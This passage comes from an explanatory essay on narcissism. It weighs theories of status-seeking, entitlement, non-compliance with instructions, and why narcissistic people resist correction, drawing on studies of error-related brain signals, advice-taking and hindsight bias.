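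Mahadevan acknowledges that there is much less research on vulnerable narcissism, and most of it concerns how much status people think they have. Her argument is also mainly that people high in vulnerable narcissism act as doves would. She cites no evidence that these people lose less rank by holding back than they would by competing, which would be needed to show that the strategy benefits them.

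Aggression is another difficulty, because both kinds of narcissism are associated with more aggression, and doves should avoid fights. Mahadevan replies that someone who gives way to stronger people may still attack weaker ones. Some studies link grandiose narcissism to unprovoked and face-to-face aggression, and vulnerable narcissism to retaliation and anonymous attacks online. These findings fit her reply, but she leaves the question of whom each group attacks to future work.

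It is also unclear why a cautious strategy would need narcissism. In hierometer theory, low self-esteem is enough to make a person back down. Vulnerable narcissism adds entitlement and antagonism, and neither obviously helps someone avoid losing rank. Mahadevan herself calls for research that separates vulnerable narcissism from low self-esteem.

### Does narcissism pay in evolutionary terms?

The broader evolutionary argument is that narcissism survives because it helps people in short-term competition. *The evolution of personality disorders* describes narcissism as a gamble that takes people to the top of a hierarchy if it succeeds and crushes them if it fails. Natural selection can favour such a gamble if people who take it leave more descendants on average, whether or not it makes anyone happy or good.

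The possible benefits are more mates and better access to resources. A person who gains these quickly may have more children even if his friends and partners later tire of him. This would explain why narcissism can persist although people's admiration for narcissistic group members often fades, but it would not by itself explain why people differ so much in narcissism. The review discusses several general explanations for such differences, one of which is that a strategy can work best when it is rare. For example, exploiting others works while most people cooperate.

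The same review's point about anxiety could also help defend an inflated self-view. A smoke alarm that often goes off for burnt toast may be working well, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. Similarly, overestimating one's rank could be useful if missing a chance to rise is worse than trying and failing. This would answer the objection that a narcissistic person's gauge reads too high. But it depends on failed attempts doing little harm, and hierometer theory assumes that they are often harmful.

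Little of the argument has direct support. The natural test of evolutionary success is how many children people have over their lives. The review cites evidence that people with "cluster B" disorders, a group that includes NPD and antisocial personality disorder, have about three times as many sexual partners as others and more children. That evidence doesn't isolate narcissism, and it concerns diagnosed disorders rather than the ordinary trait. For narcissism itself, the review relies on indirect evidence that links narcissism to status, and status to mates and children. The second link has become less clear in modern populations, where birth control separates sex from reproduction.

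O'Rourke, McDermott and Hatemi (2026), in *Narcissism as an Adaptive Trait for Successful Migration*, looked for evidence of the argument in migration. They reasoned that confidence and self-interest help people when they first move to a new country, while settled life depends more on stable relationships, so narcissism should be highest among migrants and fall in later generations. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in 2021 and 870 in 2023, using a different questionnaire each time. Immigrants scored higher on narcissism than Americans of the third generation or later, by about half a standard deviation in the first survey and two-thirds in the second. First-generation Americans, whom the researchers counted separately from immigrants, also scored higher than the third generation. The researchers stress that these are differences in an ordinary trait and do not mean that immigrants are narcissists.

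The pattern fits the prediction, but it has several possible explanations. Narcissistic people may be more willing to leave home or more likely to succeed abroad, or migrating may make people more narcissistic. The researchers say they cannot tell these explanations apart, and they had no data on people who stayed behind, went back or died on the way. They also compared different generations at one point in time rather than following families. Above all, they did not measure whether narcissistic migrants did better than others, so the surveys do not show that narcissism helped them.

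### Where the two views still disagree

Grandiose narcissism has mostly not gone wrong for the person who has it. Mahadevan reports that people high in it tend to have high self-esteem and be satisfied with their lives. Vulnerable narcissism usually comes with low self-esteem, depression and anxiety. Even if holding back protects vulnerable narcissists' rank, the drive for status is still bad for them.

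Under either account, narcissism can still harm other people. *From Spark to Strain?*, a paper on relationship satisfaction, describes narcissistic people as seeking admiration while behaving in ways that damage their relationships. So narcissism can be both a successful strategy and a serious problem, as in the case of the admired bully.

Whether narcissism fulfils its function depends on which function is meant. Boasting may win a person status for a few months, which is a success if the function is to gain rank quickly but a failure if it is to keep it. We can't infer from either outcome how many descendants boastful people left in the past. Much of the apparent disagreement between this view and the first comes from judging the same behaviour by different standards. Grapsas et al. could be right that narcissistic people pursue status too rigidly for their friendships to last, even if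 the trait paid off for their ancestors.

The two views conflict over what people do when they lose status. In the SPIN model, Martin, the designer who lost the project to Leila, belittles her to regain status. According to hierometer theory, his self-regard should fall and he should defer to her.

There is some evidence that narcissistic people give way when they lose status, and some that they fight back. In an experiment that Jordan and Mahadevan cite, losing a competition made people temporarily less grandiose and more vulnerable, which fits giving way. They also cite findings that people high in antagonistic narcissism tend to feel that their status is under attack and are more critical and unfriendly in daily life, which fits fighting back. Mahadevan and Jordan proposed that people withdraw only after attacking has failed, which would reconcile the two. Researchers could measure people's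 narcissism, lower their status in a real group, and observe whether those with high scores back down or retaliate.

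## Third view: entitlement and antagonism do the damage, not the wish for status

Many people want status badly and never belittle a rival. Leila may have wanted to lead the project as much as Martin did, and if the director had chosen him, she might have been disappointed and gone back to work. According to a third view, the two designers competed because they both wanted status, but Martin insulted Leila out of entitlement (he thought the lead was his by right) and antagonism (he didn't much care whom he hurt to get it).

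The SPIN model also includes entitlement, which makes an attack feel acceptable to a person already chasing status. On the third view, entitlement and antagonism are the main fault, and the wish for status is an ordinary motive that happens to accompany them. If so, narcissism is not a status drive gone wrong, and a machine could in principle have the drive without the entitlement and antagonism.

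### Two accounts of the core of narcissism

Two models of how narcissistic traits fit together support this view, although neither is a theory of status. In *Thinking structurally about narcissism*, Miller, Lynam and colleagues analysed the FFNI and found three groups of traits: agentic extraversion, neuroticism and antagonism. These groups give the "trifurcated" model its name and correspond to the agentic, neurotic and antagonistic features that Grapsas et al. describe. Of the three, grandiose and vulnerable narcissism share only antagonism, so the model treats it as the core.

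Krizan and Herlache (2018), in *The Narcissism Spectrum Model*, put a narrower feature, entitled self-importance, at the centre of narcissism. This is an inflated sense of how much one matters and deserves. In their account, temperament and social experience determine how it shows. It appears as hubris and exhibitionism in bold people who go after rewards, and as resentment and defensiveness in people more concerned with avoiding threats.

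Most narcissistic people fit both models, but some others fit one better than the other. A swindler who robs pensioners without believing he deserves their money is highly antagonistic, so he has the core of narcissism in the trifurcated model but not in the spectrum model. A man who believes he is owed great things but never exploits anyone has the whole core in the spectrum model but only part of it in the trifurcated model. The spectrum model's narrower definition makes it easier to distinguish narcissism from psychopathy, which also involves callousness and exploitation.

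*Exploring the structure of narcissism* (Crowe, Lynam and colleagues, 2019) pooled the main narcissism questionnaires. The dissertation version, *Developing a Comprehensive Narcissism Structure* (Crowe, 2020), gives the details. 591 American adults rated their agreement with 287 statements, which Crowe cut to 215 by removing near-duplicates. He then used factor analysis, which groups statements people tend to answer alike, to sort the statements into one group, then two, then more.

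When Crowe divided the statements into two groups, the groups matched grandiose and vulnerable narcissism. When he divided them into three, the new group drew on both and covered exploiting people, feeling entitled and lacking empathy, which closely matched the antagonism of the trifurcated model. But most entitlement scales correlated with agentic extraversion at least as strongly as with antagonism. This would make sense if entitlement linked the two, as the spectrum model implies, but Crowe points out that entitlement should then have formed its own group when he divided the statements further, and it never did.

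The table shows how some of the scales correlated with the three groups. Proactive aggression is aggression for gain, and reactive aggression is a response to provocation.

| Scale | Agentic extraversion | Neuroticism | Antagonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acclaim-seeking | .69 | .07 | .17 |
| Preferring to be in charge | .75 | .04 | .22 |
| Entitlement | .75 | .36 | .67 |
| Exploitativeness | .46 | .31 | .79 |
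| Proactive aggression | .20 | .18 | .43 |
| Reactive aggression | .13 | .36 | .24 |

These are some of the best figures for the third view. People who want acclaim, which is close to wanting status, are only slightly more antagonistic than others. Proactive aggression goes mainly with antagonism, at a correlation of .43. It also correlates with agentic extraversion at .20, but agentic extraversion correlates with antagonism at .50, and that overlap alone would produce a correlation of about .22 (.50 × .43). So assertive, self-promoting people seem to be more proactively aggressive only to the extent that they are also antagonistic.

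All the answers, including those about aggression, were self-reports. Crowe also used statements from the narcissism scales to help define the groups, then correlated the same scales with those groups. But *Profiling narcissism* (2025) found a similar division with a different method. Of the two sides of grandiose narcissism, rivalry accounted for aggression, and admiration accounted for extraversion.

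Antagonism and the wish for status are less cleanly separated in Mahadevan and Jordan's samples. Rivalry correlated at .82 with Crowe's antagonism group, so on the third view it should have little to do with wanting status. The link between rivalry and wanting status was modest in one of their samples but more than twice as strong in another, where it is hard to dismiss the wish for status as irrelevant.

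### What entitlement is and how psychologists measure it

Entitlement is a belief about what other people owe you. An employee who asks for a raise because she brought in the firm's biggest client gives a reason her boss can check. An entitled employee believes he is owed the raise, and having achieved nothing need not weaken that belief.

Campbell, Bonacci and colleagues, in *Psychological Entitlement* (2004), distinguish entitlement from two ordinary kinds of claim. People can deserve a reward for their work or character, as a hard worker deserves good pay, or have a right to something under a social arrangement, as pensioners have a right to benefits they paid for. Both claims are tied to a particular situation, while psychological entitlement is a general expectation that someone carries from one situation to the next.

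Campbell and colleagues developed the Psychological Entitlement Scale to measure entitlement, narrowing 57 statements to nine. These include "Great things should come to me" and "I feel entitled to more of everything", and another is about deserving a place on the first lifeboat off the Titanic. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the average student slightly disagreed. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of .70 between tests two months apart. They correlated at .50 with the NPI but only .13 with self-esteem. The weak correlation with self-esteem supports a point in *Who develops pandemic fatigue?*, a study of who stopped following distancing rules, that people can feel entitled to special treatment without having an inflated sense of their own worth.

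To test whether the entitlement scale predicted behaviour, Campbell and colleagues offered Halloween candy to 75 students who had filled in the questionnaires. The experimenter brought out a bucket labelled for the university's child development laboratory and told the students to take as much as they thought they deserved. Each chose out of the others' sight. They took 2.5 pieces on average, and those with higher entitlement scores tended to take more (a correlation of .24).

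Taking sweets meant for children wins nobody admiration, so a wish for status is an unlikely explanation. But the effect was small, and it fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for gender. In another study, 71 students imagined working for an internet company that had to cut salaries. None of them had done any work there, but the more entitled ones said they deserved more pay than their six imaginary colleagues (.30).

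A high score can also reflect different kinds of entitlement. *Are youths' feelings of entitlement always "bad"?*, a study of 466 college students, separates exploitive entitlement, which involves expecting special treatment and taking advantage of people, from a non-exploitive kind based on self-worth and fairness. Students high in either kind scored higher on the scale. Campbell and colleagues themselves mention research suggesting that people with too little entitlement may be paid less. If entitlement does the damage, the exploitive kind is presumably responsible, but the total score doesn't distinguish it from the other kind.

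### The cycle of entitlement and disappointment

In 2016 the psychologists Joshua Grubbs and Julie Exline proposed a cycle that could explain why entitlement often survives repeated disappointment. An entitled person expects more than he is likely to get, so he is often disappointed. Because he thought he had a right to what he wanted, he sees the disappointment as an injustice. He then feels that the world owes him something, and his expectations rise again.

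Suppose a student feels entitled to the top mark for an average essay and gets a middling one. He concludes that the teacher marked him unfairly, and he expects the teacher to make up for it on the next assignment. A classmate who got the same mark, but had only hoped for the top one, might conclude that her essay was weaker than she thought.

Evidence for the last step of the cycle comes from the Cornell psychologist Emily Zitek, who told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that her research had found that unjust treatment makes people feel more entitled. It is less certain that the whole cycle continues for years. Campbell and colleagues, who include Exline, suspected in 2004 that entitlement declines with age as people discover that life doesn't always give them what they want, which is nearly the opposite prediction. Both predictions could be true if disappointment leads most people to expect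 less, but not those who treat it as an injustice.

The cycle could also complicate hierometer theory, in which a loss of status lowers self-regard and makes people back down. Someone who loses status may well stop thinking he is superior but still think that others owe him something. Grandiose and vulnerable people feel entitled for different reasons, so a defeat might move a person from one reason to the other without making him feel less entitled.

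### Why entitled people ignore instructions

Zitek and Alexander Jordan, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, studied a minor but common problem with entitled people, their failure to follow instructions. Government Executive's *There's a Trick To Getting Entitled Employees to Stop Complaining* (2017) describes their six studies. In the first, more than 200 people completed an online entitlement questionnaire and then a word search, with detailed instructions on what kinds of words to look for and in which order. The more entitled people were, the less likely they were to follow the instructions.

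The next three studies tested possible reasons for the gap between more and less entitled people. Participants considered everyday tasks, such as formatting a report or crossing the road at a particular spot, and the researchers varied the circumstances to see what would close the gap.

Entitled people might ignore instructions because they find them personally inconvenient, in which case they should comply when it takes little effort. They might also dislike being controlled, in which case gentler wording should help. VICE's *Entitled people don't like to follow instructions* reports that neither change solved the problem. The researchers also considered whether entitled people expected to get away with disobeying, so they told participants that anyone who disobeyed would definitely be punished. Zitek had expected everyone to comply then, but entitled people still complied less than others.

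These results weaken all three explanations but don't rule them out. A person who hates control may feel controlled by even the politest request. The situations were also hypothetical, and an imagined punishment is easier to defy than a real one.

The last two studies looked at fairness. HealthDay's *Why the entitled think rules don't apply to them* describes one in which participants received an offer to split $10 with someone else. If they refused, neither person got any money. Entitled people were more likely to refuse an uneven split, even though refusing cost them a few dollars. In the other study, they were more likely to think that instructions were unfair and to ignore them. Medical Xpress' *Entitled people don't follow instructions because they see them as 'unfair'* (2017) reports the conclusion that entitled people see instructions as an unfair imposition on them.

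Perceived unfairness is the best-supported explanation of those the researchers tested. It explains why entitled people refuse to comply even at a loss to themselves, which selfishness alone does not. But the researchers measured people's entitlement rather than changing it, and someone who has already decided to ignore an instruction may call it unfair afterwards to justify the decision. Zitek and Jordan tentatively suggest having a peer give the instructions instead of an authority figure, because entitled people might then think them fairer.

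Later research looked for the same pattern during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ignoring instructions could have serious consequences. PsyPost's *Psychological entitlement predicts non-compliance with COVID-19 health guidelines, study finds* (2020) describes work by Zitek and Rachel Schlund in which more entitled Americans were less likely to follow health guidelines. *Follow or not follow?* (2021) likewise found that entitlement predicted lower compliance with distancing instructions. That study relied on people's reports of their own behavior, but it concerned real rules rather than instructions for a word search.

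Zitek told PsyPost that entitled people who ignore instructions will probably be punished, see the punishment as unjust and feel even more entitled as a result. If she is right, a manager who responds to defiance with ever stricter penalties may be making the entitlement worse.

### Whether entitlement is itself a claim to rank

One objection to the third view is that entitlement and the wish for status may be the same thing. People who feel entitled think they deserve more than others, which sounds like thinking they have a higher rank. Campbell and colleagues asked students to choose among diagrams in which a circle labelled "me" ranged from much smaller to much larger than three circles for other people. More entitled students tended to choose larger "me" circles (.29).

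The researchers also gave 150 students an imaginary forestry task much like the one Campbell later ran with groups. Entitlement was associated with wanting to make more profit than the other companies (.22), but not with fearing that the others wanted to do the same.

Crowe's results also partly support the objection. When he divided the statements into five groups, scores on the entitlement scale correlated at .85 with the grandiosity group and .59 with antagonism. He suggests that expecting special treatment may simply follow from believing that one is special. Experimental evidence also suggests that making people feel more entitled makes them want status more.

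Even the findings about instructions can also be read as evidence of concern about status. An instruction puts the person who gives it above the person who receives it, at least for a moment. Scott Krakower, a psychiatrist interviewed by HealthDay, thought entitled people might object simply to being asked to do something. Refusing the smaller share of $10 could similarly be a refusal to accept a lower place, and entitled people may call anything that puts them below someone else "unfair".

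I would not go so far as to say the two are identical, because each can occur without the other. <br>

People can want status without feeling entitled to it, as when a novelist longs for a prize but doesn't think the judges owe it to her. They can also feel entitled to things they want for other reasons, like a passenger who claims the first lifeboat because he wants to live. In Crowe's data, acclaim-seeking correlated only weakly with antagonism, while entitlement correlated strongly with both antagonism and agentic extraversion. The objection is therefore stronger against separating the wish for status from entitlement than against separating it from callousness and exploitation.

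There is also some evidence that wanting status can do harm by itself. In the experiment with the imaginary party guest, people said they would retaliate more when their desire for status was heightened. An imagined response to a provocation is very different from exploiting people, but the strict form of the third view predicts no such effect unless the procedure also made people feel entitled.

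The best way to test this view would be an experiment that changed entitlement and the desire for status separately. SPSP's *Look Who's Talking* describes a writing task that could change entitlement. Some participants list reasons why they deserve more than others and should get their way, and the rest list reasons why they don't and shouldn't. Researchers could combine this task with a procedure that heightens the desire for status, then give everyone a chance to exploit a partner for money. If only the entitlement task increased exploitation, the third view would gain a lot of support. If heightening the desire for status increased exploitation while entitlement stayed the same, the first view would. If raising either one always raised the other, there would be little point in treating them as separate causes.

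In Jordan and Mahadevan's four-week study, a rise in antagonism predicted a stronger wish for status later, but a stronger wish for status did not reliably predict a later rise in antagonism. This is some evidence against the view that the wish for status produces the antagonism. *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in the same study, grandiose narcissism tended to fall after students felt more accepted and liked. A longer study could check whether feeling accepted reduces entitlement, the wish for status or both.

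Researchers could separate rank from fairness in the instruction experiments by varying the two independently. Participants might receive a fair instruction from someone junior to them, or an unfair one from someone whose approval would raise their standing. A person who mainly cares about rank should resist the first and accept the second, while a person who mainly cares about what others owe him should do the reverse.

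## Why correction often fails: hidden insecurity or insensitivity to error

Narcissistic people often seem to learn little from being wrong, even though learning from their mistakes would improve their work and win them more respect. Entitlement may explain why they reject an instruction as unfair, but it doesn't explain why they would reject evidence of their own mistakes. Psychologists have two main explanations for this: hidden insecurity and insensitivity to error.

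The first, the mask model, comes from psychoanalysts such as Sigmund Freud, Otto Kernberg and Heinz Kohut. In this model, a narcissistic person's confidence hides a deep insecurity. Criticism might expose that insecurity, so he is always watching for it and reacts strongly when he is criticized.

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, including judging how well one has done. According to the metacognitive model, a narcissistic person really is secure in his inflated opinion of himself, and he keeps it by paying little attention to his errors and explaining away the ones he can't ignore.

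### What each account predicts

Suppose Martin, the designer who lost the project to Leila, presents a budget with a mistake in it, and an accountant shows him the correct total. Under either model, he might reply that the mistake is trivial or that the accountant doesn't understand the project. So we learn little about which model is right by watching someone reject a correction.

The models differ about what happens before Martin replies. If the mask model is right, he notices the mistake at once and it hurts. He privately thinks less of himself than he lets on, and reassuring him about something else he values should make the correction easier to accept. If the metacognitive model is right, he barely notices the mistake. Reassurance should make little difference because he already feels secure. Having him work out what he should have done differently, a step he would otherwise skip, might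 help more.

Martin could also notice the mistake quickly and then push it out of mind. Some supporters of the mask model propose this sequence. It makes the model harder to test, because a weak reaction may only mean researchers measured it too late.

### The brain's response to a mistake

Researchers can get around this problem by measuring a reaction that comes too early for anyone to compose a face-saving answer. About 50 milliseconds after someone presses the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief dip in voltage called the error-related negativity. It comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that helps people adjust after mistakes. Robins, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Narcissism Is Associated With Blunted Error‐Related Brain Activity* that narcissistic people should have a larger dip if the mask model is right and a smaller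 one if the metacognitive model is right.

In one study, 144 students at the University of Southampton did the flanker task. Five arrowheads appeared for a fifth of a second, and the student pressed a key to show which way the middle one pointed. On half of the 304 trials, the outer arrowheads pointed the other way, which made it easy to press the wrong key. The students made about 21 errors on average. Afterwards they completed the NARQ, a questionnaire that scores admiration and rivalry separately.

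In a second study, 50 students did the same task but saw "Correct" or "Incorrect" after each response. The table shows how narcissism correlated with the error signal. Positive numbers mean that more narcissistic students had a smaller ("blunted") signal.

| Sample | Overall narcissism | Admiration | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 students, no feedback | .22 | .20 | .13 |
| 50 students, feedback on every trial | .30 | .41 | .07 |
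| Both samples combined | .24 | .25 | .12 |

These results favour the metacognitive model, mainly for admiration. The correlations with rivalry were not statistically significant, although in the combined data rivalry correlated with a blunted signal (.17) after the researchers subtracted each student's response to correct answers.

The more narcissistic students made no more errors than the others, so they were not visibly careless. They might still have cared less about a dull task with arrows. Robins and colleagues cite evidence that narcissistic people put in less effort when a task gives them no chance to look good.

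The evidence is still fairly weak. The second study began with 120 students, but 28 of them made no errors and another 34 made too few to give a reliable signal. In the first sample, the data were only about three times as likely with a link between narcissism and the signal as without one. The link explains about 6% of the differences between students. The researchers also did not measure whether students with a blunted signal learned less.

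A blunted signal is also common in people who are impulsive, antisocial or dependent on drugs, so it may not be specific to narcissism. But if a general antisocial tendency caused it, we would expect it to be linked mainly to rivalry, the more hostile side of narcissism, and it wasn't.

### A study with the opposite result

An earlier experiment found a larger error signal in some narcissistic people. In *Narcissism and the perception of failure*, Mück, Mattes and colleagues (2023) tested 89 students at the University of Cologne. The students had to press a key only when a green arrow pointed the same way as the arrow before it. Halfway through, the experimenter showed each student fake results that ranked them well below the norm and told them to be faster and more accurate in the second half.

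Students higher in rivalry had a larger gap between their responses to errors and to correct answers, as the mask model predicts. Admiration was unrelated to this gap. The researchers also measured a later signal, 150 to 300 milliseconds after the answer, that has been linked to consciously noticing an error. This signal should be weaker in narcissistic people if they detect errors quickly and then suppress them, but it was related to neither rivalry nor admiration.

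Robins and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. Narcissistic people may normally take little notice of errors, while those high in rivalry become vigilant once someone openly criticises them. But the fake results did not change the link between rivalry and the error signal. If criticism had caused the vigilance, the link should have been stronger in the second half.

The idea could still be right if the task was threatening from the start. Students saw "Too Slow" whenever they missed a personal time limit, which happened on nearly half of their correct key presses. But nobody has tested whether these messages made rivalrous students vigilant.

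The studies differed in other ways too. The Cologne students answered the narcissism questionnaire before the task, which Robins and colleagues think may have put them on guard. The Cologne task also required students to hold back a response rather than choose between two. Robins and colleagues also question whether everyone in Cologne made enough errors, but Mück and colleagues had excluded the two students who made fewer than six in either half.

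The Southampton data provide some support for the idea that admiration weakens the response to errors. Only the Cologne study supports the idea that rivalry strengthens it, and the Southampton results for rivalry point, if anything, in the other direction.

### Do narcissistic people privately dislike themselves?

The mask model also claims that narcissistic people are insecure underneath. If so, making them feel more secure should reduce their sensitivity to threats. Hardaker and Tsakanikos (2026), in *Re-Examining the Link Between Grandiose Narcissism, Self-Esteem and the Processing of Negative*, tested this in 180 students, nearly all of them women. Half unscrambled sentences about a value they had rated as important, such as religion or science, and the other half unscrambled neutral sentences. The first task is a form of self-affirmation, which reminds people of a source of worth that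 criticism doesn't threaten.

The students then decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were words. Before each string, a negative or neutral word flashed for 35 milliseconds, hidden between rows of random letters so that the students would not consciously read it. Some of the strings were negative words about a person's worth, such as "worthless". Someone alert to threats should recognise these faster after a negative word has flashed.

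Without self-affirmation, students who scored higher on a "special person" part of the NPI responded faster (a correlation of −.23 with reaction time), but with it there was no reliable link. The mask model predicts this pattern, but the finding is fragile. The "special person" statements hardly measure a single trait, since their reliability is only .37 and researchers usually want at least .7. The link also appeared only when the word followed the flash very quickly.

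Other parts of the NPI did not show the same pattern. Exhibitionism was not linked to reaction times in either group. Students who scored higher on power were reliably faster only after self-affirmation, the reverse of the prediction. Hardaker and Tsakanikos call their evidence preliminary. It comes from a reanalysis of data they had already published, so it isn't a fresh confirmation of their earlier work.

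When asked directly, narcissistic people report little self-dislike. Two large reviews that Hardaker and Tsakanikos cite found that more narcissistic people have slightly higher self-esteem (correlations of .29 and .28). A defender of the mask model can reply that someone who hides his insecurity from friends will also hide it from a questionnaire. In the new study, people with higher "special person" scores did agree more with statements like "I feel I do not have much to be proud of" (.22), but this is the same unreliable scale, and the other two scales showed no such link.

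Findings are also mixed on whether failure lowers narcissistic people's self-esteem. Di Pierro, Fanti and colleagues (2023) describe some studies in which people high in grandiose narcissism lost self-esteem after failures and social setbacks, and others that did not confirm this. The two sides of narcissism, admiration and rivalry, may explain part of these differences. According to research that Mück and colleagues cite, self-esteem is stable in people high in admiration but fragile in those high in rivalry.

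Bodily reactions can show what people won't admit. In Koskinen, Henttonen and colleagues' *Putting self at stake by telling a story* (2024), 42 people each told a stranger about a narrow escape. In about half of the pairs, the stranger had secret instructions to count words beginning with K, which made the story hard to follow. Storytellers higher in grandiose narcissism sweated more when their listener was distracted.

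With so few pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only very strong links. Koskinen and colleagues also mention other studies in which grandiose people had weaker skin responses to social threats. Sweating doesn't prove insecurity either, because a man who is sure of his own importance may sweat from anger when a stranger ignores him.

Any sensitivity narcissistic people have seems to be mostly about themselves. In *Reduced social brain coupling to others’ face threats in narcissism*, Piispanen, Tuominen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 58 people who were watching someone else receive humiliating feedback. In two regions involved in understanding others, brain activity was less similar from person to person in the highly narcissistic group than in the less narcissistic one. The researchers take this as a sign of reduced empathy, though it could also mean that narcissistic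 viewers were thinking about different things.

Narcissistic people are also surprisingly open about some of their faults. The psychologist Erika Carlson surveyed 86 students and 234 people online, according to the British Psychological Society. The more narcissistic ones described themselves as condescending and boastful, and they knew that others saw them that way. This openness doesn't fit well with the idea that narcissism hides insecurity. But admitting to arrogance is easy if you think you have something to be arrogant about, and people who admit to it wouldn't necessarily admit to being incompetent.

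### Discrediting feedback and dismissing advice

When narcissistic people receive criticism, they often question its quality. Robins and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Kernis and Sun in which narcissistic people who received negative feedback saw it as a poor guide to their ability and rated the person who gave it as less competent. Another study from that period, by Smalley and Stake, found much the same, but it had no comparison group that received positive feedback, so narcissistic people may have thought poorly of the test whatever their result.

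Hidden insecurity and insensitivity to error can both explain why a narcissist who gets a bad mark calls the evaluator incompetent. Doing so could soothe a wounded person, but a secure and overconfident person would do it too. Someone who is certain of his own talent may distrust a bad mark just as we distrust a thermometer that reads 50 degrees on a snowy day.

Advice is a useful comparison because it is much less threatening than being told you failed. In a typical experiment, participants estimate some quantity, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. On average, they move only about 30% of the way towards the adviser's estimate. If I guess that a stranger weighs 70 kilograms and my adviser says 90, moving that far would make my final answer 76, while averaging the two estimates would give 80.

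In three studies, Kausel, Culbertson and colleagues (2015), in *Too arrogant for their own good?*, compared two explanations for why narcissistic people might move even less toward advice. They might be more confident in their own estimates, or they might think less of other people's. A low opinion of the advice accounted for the link between narcissism and ignoring advice, but confidence did not. However, trait narcissism predicted ignoring advice only after the researchers adjusted for extraversion. Without that adjustment, the link appeared only when they measured how narcissistic people were at the time.

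In their fourth study, Kausel and colleagues told some participants that they would have to explain and justify how they reached their decisions. Narcissistic people in this group were especially likely to dismiss advice. The researchers think that most people become more modest when they expect someone to examine their reasoning, while narcissistic people keep promoting themselves, though the study did not measure self-promotion directly. Still, the result suggests that a narcissistic manager may not listen more if he knows he must defend his decisions.

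Across studies, narcissism is only weakly associated with taking less advice. *Don't tell me what to do! Narcissism and advice taking* (Stöcker and Schütz, 2024) combined 11 studies with 2,697 participants and found a correlation of −.12. The correlation was about −.15 in peer-reviewed work and −.04 in unpublished work, although the difference was not statistically significant. Narcissistic people dismissed experts about as much as ordinary advisers. If they mainly resented anyone who outranked them, we might expect them to resist expert advice more.

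Stöcker and Schütz had also hoped to compare advice given in private with advice given in public, but found no studies that varied this. The comparison would be informative because a person who ignores advice to protect his status should take it more readily in private, while someone who really thinks other people are fools should ignore it either way. The reasons for ignoring advice are also less settled than Kausel and colleagues' results suggest, because a later study by O'Reilly and Hall found that narcissistic people's overestimation of their own competence did play a part.

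### Hindsight and learning

To learn from a mistake, a person has to accept that he could have acted differently. Howes and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Robins and colleagues, found that narcissistic people tended to think they had known the outcome all along when their predictions came true, but that nobody could have seen it coming when their predictions failed. They also did less counterfactual thinking (imagining what they should have done instead).

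For example, if Martin predicts that a product will sell well and it does, he credits his own foresight. If it flops, he blames an unpredictable market. Either way, he sees no reason to change how he makes predictions.

Everyone does this to some extent. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* describes a study in which business students thought their successes had been predictable but their failures had not. It also mentions research in which people who had bought a losing stock thought the loss had been less foreseeable than onlookers did. So narcissistic people seem to have a stronger form of a common habit.

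The habit can change. When Howes and colleagues prompted narcissistic people to think about what they should have done differently, hindsight bias fell and learning improved. The metacognitive model predicts this, because the prompt supplies the missing step. The result is harder to explain with the mask model. If narcissistic people avoid thinking about their mistakes because it hurts, making them dwell on those mistakes should make them defensive. A supporter of the mask model could reply that a neutral question about what to do next time is less painful than an accusation, so the result doesn't show which model is right.

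For evidence from outside the laboratory, the research review *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship* describes a survey of 180 entrepreneurs whose businesses had failed in the previous three years. The more narcissistic ones learned less from the failure, especially if it had done them a lot of social harm. The review attributes this to a need to protect fragile self-esteem, as in the mask model. But a person with solid self-esteem who cares a lot about his reputation could also have reason not to discuss a public failure.

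Correction does not always fail. Robins and colleagues mention a study in which narcissistic people performed better, and were more willing to take on difficult tasks, after negative feedback but not after neutral feedback. Criticism may spur them to prove the critic wrong, which is different from learning, since they can try harder while still believing their first attempt was fine.

### The wording of a correction

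If narcissistic people hear correction as an attack on their rank, more respectful wording might help. Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2026), in *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters*, tested this with 776 Israeli parents. Each watched one of two AI-generated videos, about 50 seconds long, in which children from two families reach a playground slide at the same time. In one version, a parent talks about fairness, taking turns and making sure everyone feels all right. In the other, the parent calmly but firmly claims priority and leaves no room for discussion. Viewers imagined they were the parent being spoken to.

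The table gives their average responses. "Reactance" is the anger and resistance people feel when someone seems to restrict their freedom.

| Response | Respectful version | Status-challenging version |
|---|---|---|
| Felt recognised as legitimate (1–7) | 5.10 | 3.01 |
| Felt a threat to their freedom (1–5) | 2.84 | 3.57 |
| Reactance (1–5) | 2.12 | 3.42 |
| Thought well of the speaker (1–7) | 5.11 | 2.81 |
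| Wanted to take turns (1–5) | 4.28 | 4.16 |
| Wanted to insist on priority (1–5) | 2.74 | 2.96 |

The respectful version made parents feel much better about the speaker but only slightly changed what they wanted to do. The speakers also differed in tone and posture, and one proposed sharing while the other claimed the right to go first, so the words alone may not explain the difference.

Besser and Zeigler-Hill found no support for their predictions that parents high in rivalry would react especially badly to the status challenge and that parents high in admiration would respond especially well to recognition. Parents higher in rivalry felt somewhat more reactance and were keener to insist on priority, but they differed from other parents by about the same amount in both versions. The sample was large enough to detect even a small difference, so the null result is some evidence against the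 predictions.

It suggests that respectful wording is worth using with everyone but is not a special remedy for narcissism. It also counts against the idea that rivalrous people are unusually alert to slights in this setting. But the parents were imagining the encounter, and nobody had shown them that they were wrong. A real correction at work, in front of colleagues, could produce a different result.

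### Which account fits which side of narcissism

The metacognitive model fits admiration fairly well. People high in admiration had a blunted error signal in both Southampton samples and tend to have stable self-esteem. I would treat this only as a promising hypothesis, because both samples came from one research group and the Cologne study found no link with admiration.

The mask model fits rivalry better than admiration, but the case for it is weaker. That case depends mostly on the Cologne result and the evidence of fragile self-esteem. The Southampton results count against it, as does the playground study, in which rivalrous parents were more resistant in general but no more sensitive to a challenge.

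People high in vulnerable narcissism are insecure and sensitive to criticism, much as the mask model describes, but they do little to hide it. They tend to avoid feedback and to dwell on any they get, and trying to dismiss it seems to leave them more ashamed. The evidence about them comes mainly from self-reports, and Stöcker and Schütz found no studies of whether such people take advice.

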